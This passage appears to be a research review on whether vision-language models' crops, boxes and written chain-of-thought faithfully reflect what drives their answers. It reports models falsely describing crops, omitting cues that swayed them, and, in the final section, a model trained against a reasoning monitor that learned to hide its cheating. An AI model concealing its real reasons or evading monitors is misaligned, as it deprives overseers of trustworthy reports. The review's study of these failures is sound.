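Hou and colleagues recognise that a model can crop the correct region without using the crop, so they also replaced every returned crop with a random one from elsewhere in the image.

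| Share of V* examples that changed | CodeV | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 82.7% | 5.2% | 28.3% |
| Later tool calls | 44.5% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| Final answer | 8.9% | 5.2% | 1.0% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its crops. The crops clearly influence what it writes and does next, but bad crops changed its final answers only slightly more often than they changed those of DeepEyes. Hou and colleagues explain that CodeV often responded to a bad crop by reasoning in text or answering directly.

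Another version of CodeV, trained from the same fine-tuned model but rewarded only for accuracy, drifted toward text-only reasoning and scored 82.7% on V*. The comparison between the versions covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the judge's reward made the answers depend more on the crops.

Visual Rationale Learning, the method that Wang, Wang and colleagues propose, uses reference boxes instead of a judge:

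crop reward = base × sign(IoU − h) + η × ⌊max(0, IoU − h) / Δh⌋

Here h is the minimum acceptable overlap, and the second term adds a bonus of η for each full step of Δh above h. If the base is 1, h is 0.3, Δh is 0.1 and η is 0.2, a crop with an IoU of 0.55 gets a reward of 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4, while a crop with an IoU of 0.2 gets −1. Within each attempt, the method also gives good crops more of the credit for a success and bad crops more of the blame for a failure.

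The resulting model scored 90.1% on V*, compared with 88.9% for DeepEyes. In the cart example, this reward would be higher for a crop of the cart than for a crop of the pavement, but no higher for the useful crop of the cart than for the decorative one, since both have the same box.

### Rewarding crops that are sufficient and small

SCCM, by Liu and colleagues, asks more of a crop than that it contain an object. Another model must be able to answer the question from the crops alone, and the crops should be small:

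reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × sufficiency × minimality

Sufficiency is 1 if a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answers correctly from the crops and their coordinates, and 0 otherwise. Minimality is the group's average number of crop tokens divided by the number in the attempt being scored, capped at 2. If the average is 400 tokens, a sufficient crop of 200 tokens adds 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 extra point, and one of 800 tokens adds 0.25. An insufficient crop adds nothing. When Liu and colleagues left out minimality, the model learned to request almost the whole image, twice per question.

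They trained the same starting model with three different rewards and judged whether each resulting model's crops on V* were relevant and sufficient, as they had for DeepEyes.

| Reward | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 20.0% | 28.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner's curiosity reward | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| SCCM | 61.3% | 75.9% |

This is good evidence that the reward determines what the crops contain. It also shows that a bonus for tool use can backfire badly. But Liu and colleagues report results with misplaced crops only for the SCCM model and for the released versions of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, which were trained differently.

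The SCCM model's 3.66-point drop on V* with misplaced crops is a net loss of seven correct answers, compared with three for Pixel Reasoner and two for DeepEyes. The drop was statistically significant on V*, but not on either version of HR-Bench. The smaller drops on V* were not significant when the researchers used noise instead of misplaced crops (3.14 points) or covered the evidence inside the crops (2.62 points). Even if leftover text hid some of the crops' influence, the crops improved far more than their measured effect on the answers did.

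The SCCM model's reliance on the written reasoning also grew. False text lowered its accuracy by 17.8 points, a larger drop than for DeepEyes or Pixel Reasoner. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between crop quality and accuracy across models and tasks.

### Hiding the evidence

Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, change the image so that the correct response changes too. They train a model on three versions of each example:

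1. The original image, where the model should give the correct answer.
2. A copy with the evidence hidden, where it should answer "unknown".
3. A copy with irrelevant regions hidden, where the original answer is still correct.

Without the third version, the model could learn to answer "unknown" whenever it saw a mask. To make the copies automatically, a language model lists the objects the question depends on, such as "man's shirt", and a detector finds them in the image. The dataset has about 100,000 images.

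When the evidence is hidden, the model earns points for "unknown" and loses points for any other answer. It loses the most for the original correct answer, which the image no longer supports. On the other two versions, it earns points for the correct answer, for boxes that overlap the evidence and for avoiding irrelevant regions. A model that guesses "green" whatever the image shows would do well on the original images but badly on the copies with the evidence hidden, so this reward distinguishes using the evidence from guessing.

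For their test, Xu and colleagues had people mark the evidence for 1,500 questions.

| Result | DeFacto | GRIT | DeepEyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained when the evidence was hidden | 64.1% | 46.1% | 33.1% |
| Abstained when the whole image was replaced | 61.4% | 46.3% | 40.3% |
| Correct answer with wrong evidence | 5.6% | 11.6% | 11.0% |

Xu and colleagues take the abstentions as confirmation that DeFacto's correct answers depend on the visual evidence. However, DeFacto was trained to answer "unknown" and the other two models were not, so some of its advantage may come from a greater general tendency to abstain. It also gave an answer in more than a third of the cases where the evidence was hidden. Separating this tendency from reliance on the evidence would require comparing these rates with how often each model abstains when an irrelevant region of the same size is hidden.

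The test also checks only whether DeFacto needs the pixels in a region, not whether it needs the box coordinates it writes. If it abstains when a shop sign is hidden, it needed to see the sign to answer, but it may not have needed the coordinates it wrote for the sign. Randomising the coordinates as the model writes them would test whether its answer depends on them.

The full reward raised a combined score for accurate boxes and correct answers from 20.9 to 35.5. Hiding the evidence may not account for the whole gain, because the comparison version also lacked the reward for well-placed boxes.

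### Do models notice when the target is missing?

None of these rewards checks what a model writes about its crop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues checked this in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (November 2026). They call a model faithful if its reasoning and outputs are consistent with what the crop shows. By this definition, a model that crops the pavement can still be faithful if it writes that the cart isn't in the crop.

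Their audit uses V*, where annotations show the location of each target. They let a model reason up to its first tool call, then return either a crop centred on the target or a random crop without it. A judge model then checks whether the model's next passage describes the target as visible.

| Model | Denied a visible target | Claimed to see an absent target | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
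| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

FaithTwI is the researchers' own model. DeepEyes reported the target as visible almost regardless of what the crop showed, and CodeV usually reported it as absent even when it was in the centre of the crop. Half of the crops contained the target, so a model that always gave the same response would be correct 50% of the time, and neither model did much better. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner also reported the target as visible in at least 95% of plain grey or black images.

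The models also made these errors on the crops they had requested, so the substituted images don't fully explain them. DeepEyes reported the target as visible in 94.1% of the crops that missed it, and CodeV reported it as absent in 84.1% of the crops that contained it. FaithTwI reported an absent target as visible in 18.2% of cases, a higher rate than with substituted images, but only 22 of its requested crops missed the target.

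Four people labelled a sample of the responses and agreed with the judge on 95.6% of those with replaced images. They also recorded what each model did after a crop of the wrong region. FaithTwI identified the error and zoomed again in 92.4% of these cases. DeepEyes continued as if the crop showed the target in 90.9%. CodeV zoomed again in 76.2%, but it also did so after crops that showed the target, so its retries are not evidence that it had checked the image.

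DeepEyes may make false claims because it has already chosen its answer. It gave or clearly implied an answer before its first crop on 88.0% of the questions, and its final answer matched in 95.2% of those cases. This can't explain CodeV's denials, since CodeV gave or implied an answer that early on only 8.2% of the questions. CodeV's reward doesn't discourage these denials, because the judge's input doesn't include what CodeV writes about a crop.

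### How DeepEyes changed during training

Zhao and colleagues also tested their replication of DeepEyes every ten steps during its training.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| V* accuracy without tools | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| HR-Bench 4K accuracy without tools | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Claimed to see an absent target | 51.7% | 100% |
| Denied a visible target | 24.6% | 0% |

As the model got better at answering without crops, its claims about the crops stopped depending on what the crops showed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that questions the model can answer without zooming cause unfaithful tool use. The model earns the reward on these questions even if it ignores the crop, and as it improves, it can answer more questions without zooming.

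The two trends fit that hypothesis but don't establish it, because they come from one training run and could have separate causes. For example, if most crops during training contain the target, a model could learn to always claim to see it, even on questions that require zooming, because that claim would usually be right.

### Choosing questions that still need a crop

To train FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues leave the crops unscored and change the questions. They generate questions about objects no larger than 64 × 64 pixels in large images, and record the correct crop for each. During training, they keep a question only if

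accuracy with the image and correct crop − accuracy with the image alone ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum gain. They measure both accuracies on the current model, so the selection changes as the model improves. A question that the model answers correctly 25% of the time from the image and 75% of the time with the crop has a gain of 0.5. If the model already answers correctly 95% of the time, the gain can't exceed 0.05. Over the whole training run, 22.6% of the questions they checked passed. The correct crop is used only for selection, and the model has to find its own during training.

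Correct answers given without the tool earn a small extra reward, but only if at least six of the model's twelve attempts are correct and at least three of the correct attempts don't use the tool. This encourages the model to answer from the full image when it can, which makes the selection more accurate. The training also includes questions that are unanswerable because the target is hidden.

FaithTwI scored 90.1% on V* and 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K. Without the cropping tool, its HR-Bench 8K score fell 5.8 points to 71.5%. A version trained and tested without the tool scored 70.6%. These comparisons show that crops improve the model's accuracy, but not which answers depended on them.

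The selection had a much smaller effect on the audit than one might expect.

| Version of FaithTwI | Denied a visible target | Claimed to see an absent target | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |
| No reward for tool-free answers | 9.8% | 4.9% | 92.6% |
| No selection and no reward for tool-free answers | 8.9% | 7.4% | 91.9% |
| No unanswerable questions | 13.3% | 3.7% | 91.5% |
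| No worked examples before reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 96.3% | 51.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement depends on about 1,000 worked examples that the model imitates before reinforcement learning. After each crop, the reasoning in these examples describes what the crop shows and then states whether the target is fully, partly or not visible, which is the behaviour the audit measures. Zhao and colleagues say that a model can learn faithfulness from the right data "without directly supervising the reasoning process". That is true of the reinforcement learning, but the worked examples do supervise the reasoning directly.

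The table also gives mixed evidence against outcome-only rewards. The version trained without question selection or the tool-free reward was rewarded only for answers and format after the worked examples, yet it described 91.9% of the crops correctly. The version trained without the worked examples made false claims nearly as often as DeepEyes, even though its questions had been chosen to need crops. An outcome-only reward may therefore preserve accurate reporting that a model has already learned but do little to teach it.

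### Why success on one test need not carry over

These papers all use the word "faithful", but they test different things. Hou and colleagues check whether any crop contains the target, Liu and colleagues measure how the answers change when the crops change, and Zhao and colleagues check whether the next statement fits the crop. The table gives the results on V*.

| Model | Correct answer and target in a crop | Accuracy change with misplaced crops | Correct statement about the crop |
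|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 49.7% | −1.05 points | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 34.1% | −1.64 points | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 68.0% | – | 55.2% |
| SCCM | – | −3.66 points | – |
| FaithTwI | – | – | 94.5% |

CodeV was best at cropping the target but worse than Pixel Reasoner at stating whether the crop contained it. A model that often crops the wrong place can still do well on these statements if it correctly states that the target is missing. A model could also describe every crop accurately while taking all its answers from the full image.

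Counting any crop that contains the target favours models that make several attempts. In the audit's human labels, 67.5% of CodeV's first crops contained the target, about the same as DeepEyes' 66.3%, so later crops may account for some of CodeV's advantage. But Hou and colleagues found that CodeV mostly made a single call on V*, which seems to conflict with how often it zoomed again in the audit. The two studies may have run the model with different settings.

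Swapping crops can instead make a model that relies on its crops appear to ignore them. If an experimenter replaces only FaithTwI's first crop, the model usually detects that the crop is wrong, zooms in again, finds the target and answers. Its final answer is then unchanged, as it would be if it had ignored the crop. Replacing every crop, or measuring the answer's probability immediately after the first replaced crop, would distinguish the two cases.

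### Better-looking crops without more reliance

Rewarding a model for crops that a judge approves can improve the crops without making the model use them. CodeV's reward is the sum of an answer score and a crop score, and neither depends on whether the crop led to the answer. A model that decides on "green" before cropping the cart still gets full marks for both. SCCM has the same gap because its judge tests whether Qwen2.5-VL-72B can answer from the crop, not whether the trained model did. The reward for quoted evidence in long documents has this gap too.

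Judge-based rewards could still increase a model's reliance on its crops indirectly, by making the crops correct often enough to help it answer. But if the model can already answer from the full image, better crops won't improve its answers.

*FaithEyes* (2026) uses a second agent to mark each tool output, such as a crop, as helpful or unhelpful. The model receives this mark before it continues reasoning, and its reward falls as the share of failed or unhelpful calls rises. However, a helpful crop still earns credit even if the model ignores it.

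*TACO* (2026) comes closer to rewarding a model for relying on the regions it shows. It has the model answer before and after a tool call, and scores the call by the change in correctness, without a judge. A crop earns credit if it corrects a wrong answer, is penalised if it makes a correct answer wrong, and earns nothing if a correct answer stays correct.

This comparison can still credit a crop's content for a change it did not cause. In the crop-swap experiments, DeepEyes became more confident in the correct answer even after a random crop, so some of the change after a call may not depend on what the crop shows. A reward based on the difference between the effects of a real crop and a random one would remove that part.

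## Visual traces compared with written chain-of-thought

A model can also learn to write convincing reasoning that has little to do with its answer. Since 2023, researchers have tested written reasoning for this mainly by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it, or by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

### Planted cues and inserted mistakes

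Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for the new question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). The models never mentioned the pattern and wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers.

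Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer was D. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

These tests show what a model leaves out of its reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasoning a model writes affects its answer. They replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. One question asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied the figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers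 changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Yan, Xue and colleagues later adapted this test to coordinates.

Reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of algebra problems but fewer than 10% of the easier science questions. On seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could often answer confidently without reasoning. The same saturation makes crop tests hard to interpret. On one set of logic questions, the answers depended heavily on the reasoning even though it raised accuracy by only one point.

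Lanham and colleagues also tried replacing the written reasoning with dots, which was no more accurate than having no reasoning. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy. The benefit of the reasoning therefore seems to come from its content rather than from the extra tokens or the exact phrasing.

### When the cue is in the image

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the cue test to 12 vision-language models. It used 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. Each question had two versions, one with a cue toward the correct answer and one with a cue toward the wrong answer.

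The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker outline on one of the boxes, and a mirrored scene. When a model's answer followed the cue, GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or left it out.

Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason mentioned cues fairly often, but other models almost never did. Even the reasoning models mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the left-right arrangement. The omission of box thickness is a concern for systems that draw boxes on an image before answering, because the way a box is drawn can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

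Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention cues that seem reasonable to use, and they tested this on two sets of photographs. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background can be misleading. The models acknowledged relying on the background in 41% to 94% of the relevant cases. In CelebA, the task is to judge whether a person has blond hair, which is more common among the women in the photographs. The models almost never acknowledged relying on gender.

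The CelebA result is weak evidence of concealment, however. Most models were only a few percentage points less accurate on blond men and non-blond women than on everyone else, and one was more accurate. These small gaps may have arisen because one group's photographs were harder. On Waterbirds, the gaps were often much larger. LLaVA-CoT, for example, was right 95% of the time when the background matched the bird and 36% when it did not.

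Sometimes a problem is visible in the reasoning even though the cue isn't mentioned. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using such reversals as a warning sign, but the reversals were less common with image cues.

### Mentioning a cue and following it anyway

A model that mentions a cue may still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say* (2026), Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons. They added either marks to the image that pointed to a wrong option or a sentence that suggested that option. Across all 100 scenes, the model answered 50 questions correctly without cues, 91 when the marks pointed to the correct answer, and 4 when they pointed to a wrong one.

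The main comparison used 50 scenes where the model had been right without cues.

| Misleading cues | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks on the image and a sentence | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Adding the sentence made the model err more often, but it also mentioned the cues much more often. Counting only the errors where the model didn't mention the cue would have shown a large improvement. The sentence also made the suggestion stronger and gave the model something easy to mention, so the comparison doesn't show that mentioning a cue causes a model to follow it.

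When both cues were present, the model made 49 errors. It mentioned only the sentence in 35 of them, only the marks in three, both in five and neither in six. Its reasoning could therefore seem candid while omitting the marks, which alone misled it in 44 scenes. A model that draws boxes could reveal such marks by boxing them, but it could also box only the polygon, which would not reveal them.

The pattern varied across models and tasks. When the researchers added the sentence to the polygon scenes, three of the four open models made more errors overall but fewer without mentioning the cue. On recoloured photographs, all four made more errors overall and more without mentioning the cue. In small tests of commercial models, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon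 questions and mentioned them every time.

### Removing an object from the image

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (Menzat, Süss and colleagues, 2026) changes ordinary evidence instead of planting cues, which are artificial. An image editor removed one small object at a time from about 3,400 pictures. Some pictures appeared more than once, giving about 5,300 test cases. In each, eight open models answered a question about the picture before and after the change.

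The researchers measured how far the probabilities of the answer options moved:

shift = ½ Σ |probability before − probability after|

If removing a backpack changes the probabilities of three options from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3. The next step was to calculate the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. A high correlation means the model tends to mention the objects that matter to its answer.

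The average correlation was higher when the models answered first and explained afterwards than when they reasoned before answering (0.303 versus 0.200 on one dataset, and 0.264 versus 0.129 on the other). All eight models showed this pattern on both datasets. The explanations written after the answers were better guides to which objects mattered, even though they could not have influenced those answers. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-8B's evidence boxes in documents were most accurate when it already had the answer.

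Part of the difference may be noise. As a control, the researchers had the editor reproduce the picture in 500 test cases without removing anything, and tested one model on the results. The average shift in its answers was 0.079 when it reasoned first and 0.035 when it answered first, so reasoning apparently made the answers less stable even with no object removed. Random shifts unrelated to the object would lower the correlation for reasoning written before the answer.

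### Right answers from wrong descriptions

A model can answer correctly even when its reasoning describes things that aren't in the image. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) divides reasoning into steps that describe the image and steps that draw conclusions, then uses Claude 4 Sonnet to check each description against the image. It calls a description "faithful" if the image supports it, which doesn't show that the answer depended on the description. Claude's counts of unsupported steps correlated with people's counts at 0.69, so the reported rates of such steps are approximate.

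The researchers also tested a way to correct the descriptions. A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flagged each unsupported step, and the original model, ThinkLite-VL, rewrote it before continuing.

| Benchmark | Unsupported descriptions | Correct answers | Unsupported after rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 82.8% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 55.3% | 7.9% | 64.3% |
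| MMVP | 8.4% | 35.0% | 1.7% | 39.7% |

ThinkLite-VL described the images in MMVP most accurately but answered the fewest questions about them correctly. When a different model flagged the errors on MMVP, unsupported descriptions fell to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, to 32.0%. Some of the gains in the table may therefore have come from Claude flagging mistakes, which gave the smaller model information it couldn't get from the image itself.

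### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. They say a faithful explanation must be sound, affect the conclusion, and disclose all the relevant causes. Tests with planted cues reveal explanations that leave out a relevant cause.

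Barez and colleagues also describe models that get a step wrong and then use the right value without mentioning the correction. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then adds the correct length, 13, when calculating the perimeter. The answer can't have come from the written steps alone. They think this problem may be hard to remove, because a network computes many things in parallel and written reasoning can present only one sequence of steps.

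Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that leaves out a hint can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Like Barez and colleagues, they found that models rarely mentioned hints that had changed their answers. But when they put three dots in place of the reasoning that omitted the hint, the answer often changed again, in up to 72% of cases for one of the larger models. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer without mentioning the hint.

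They also sampled the reasoning for each question 128 times. If c of n attempts that followed the hint mention it, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For one small model and the professor hint, this chance approached 90% with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that the model could report the hint but often left it out for brevity. For hints in metadata or in the formatting, however, more attempts barely helped the smaller models.

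This measure can make a model seem more open than a user would find it. If 10 of 100 attempts mention the hint, a random 16 of them will include a mention 84% of the time, but a user who reads one attempt will see it only 10% of the time. The difference between hints also doesn't show why a model leaves one out, because the curve will stay nearly flat for any hint the model almost never mentions, whatever the reason.

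Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer:

- direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)
- effect through the reasoning = P(hinted answer | no hint, new reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

The new reasoning is what the model writes when it has the hint. Suppose the hinted answer starts at 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.35, so the hint's direct effect is 0.25. Removing the hint but using the new reasoning raises it to 0.40, so the effect through the reasoning is 0.30. With the professor hint, the effect through the reasoning was significant for all three of the smaller models, even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

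That effect may come largely from the answer stated in the reasoning. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and varied the text supplied before its answer. The model got 3 right with its original misled reasoning, 30 with reasoning it had written when there were no cues, and 38 with only the answer from that earlier run. When they removed the answer from the earlier reasoning, it got 1 right. The test shows that a model can follow a stated answer without needing the argument for it. It doesn't show that the other steps were useless, because the edited reasoning had also lost much of its visual detail.

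The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning can affect an answer even when it omits other causes, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning irrelevant. But a doctor who wants to know whether a referral note influenced a model's diagnosis needs the reasoning to mention the note, and it makes little difference whether the model left it out for brevity.

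Boxes can't give a complete account of a model's reasoning. A box can't represent a hint from a professor, so the hint's absence is no evidence that the model ignored it. A written explanation could have mentioned the hint, so its absence there is somewhat more informative, but the results above show that it is still weak evidence that the model ignored the hint.

### What words and regions can express

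Written reasoning can state more kinds of claim, while regions make it clearer what a claim refers to.

| What the model has to convey | In words | With regions |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several similar cups it means | Often needs a long description | A box or point identifies the cup |
| The cup is left of the plate | Can state the relation | Two boxes show both positions but not which relation mattered |
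| There is no cup on the table | Can state the absence | A box around the table doesn't say what is missing |
| The cup's colour decided the answer | Can name the colour | A box around the cup includes its shape and size too |
| The user's hint decided the answer | Can name the hint | Nothing in the image to mark |

A marked region also shows the reader where to look. If the model writes that a cup is cracked and draws a box around it, a person can find the right cup immediately. This benefit depends on accurate boxes. Uppaal and colleagues tried adding boxes from an object detector to help their judge check descriptions, but dropped them because they were often wrong and rarely helped.

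For claims about absences and relations, regions work better as a supplement to words than as a replacement. For example, "There is no cup" is easier to check if the model also boxes the whole area it searched, because the reader can then see whether the box leaves out the shelf where the cup was standing.

### A hint behind an accurate box

Balasubramanian and colleagues asked models whether a pillow or a desk was closer to the camera. The pillow was closer, but the prompt included a hint that the answer was the desk. One model reasoned that the desk couldn't be closer, then wrote "I will conclude based on the hint." A reader can tell from this text that the model answered wrongly because it followed the hint.

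Suppose the model had only drawn a box around the desk and answered "desk". The box could match the desk perfectly, and a reader would probably assume the model had misjudged the distances. A developer might then try to improve its depth perception, which wasn't the problem. To find the real cause, someone would have to ask the question again without the hint.

### A box that contradicts the text

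A visual trace can point to a cause that the written chain-of-thought omits, if that cause is in the image. Suppose a model has to classify a small landbird in front of a lake as a landbird or a waterbird. It writes, "The long bill and webbed feet suggest a waterbird", and boxes [0, 550, 1000, 1000]. The bird is at [420, 300, 560, 480], so the box contains the lake and no part of the bird. The text cites features of the bird, but the box suggests that the model relied on the background.

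The results on Waterbirds make this plausible. Llama 3.2V classified 97% of the birds correctly when the background matched and 49% when it didn't, but its text mentioned relying on the background in only 41% of the relevant cases. An experimenter could test the explanation by replacing the lake with a forest and leaving the bird unchanged. If the answer changed to "landbird", the box would have been a better guide than the text. If the answer stayed the same, the model may have put the box in the wrong place.

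A region can also reveal a misreading, as in the *SPD-Faith Bench* cases where the model attends to the right object but describes it wrongly. Users don't normally see attention maps, but a box around that object would let them compare the object with the description.

### When a trace contains both

If the words and the region disagree, the reader also needs to know which one the answer depended on. In the crop experiments, false text lowered DeepEyes' accuracy much more than misplaced crops did. But the false text supported a wrong option, so it may have worked partly as a suggested answer, like the bare answers that Rahimiakbar and colleagues supplied. Text that misdescribes the object without pointing to an option would better test the reasoning itself.

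Boxes and masks can be more informative than written chain-of-thought when objects have no convenient names, because coordinates may then be the only way to keep track of them. Even then, a reader can't assume that the answer depended on the coordinates unless someone has tested that model on that kind of task.

### Training pressure on words and boxes

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the model's reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

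A model can mention fewer shortcuts in its chain-of-thought while still taking almost as many. Suppose it takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 80 of them. After training that penalises the mentions, it takes 95 and mentions 40. Someone who counted only the mentions would think the problem had halved, although the model took just five fewer shortcuts.

Developers often put similar pressure on the boxes a model draws. TreeVGR's training, for example, rewards boxes that match the annotated objects. In the bird example, such a reward would favour a box around the bird even if the model still took its answer from the lake. This would make the box more accurate but remove the reader's only sign that the answer came from the lake.

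No published experiment seems to have tested whether this happens, but boxes can change without the answers changing much. For example, fine-tuning on document questions made Qwen3-VL-8B's boxes far more accurate but hardly affected how often it answered correctly. To test for concealment, researchers could train a model on Waterbirds with and without a reward for boxing the bird, then swap the backgrounds and count how often the answer changes although the box is on the bird. If that happened more often with the reward, the reward would have made the boxes look better while hiding what the model relied on.
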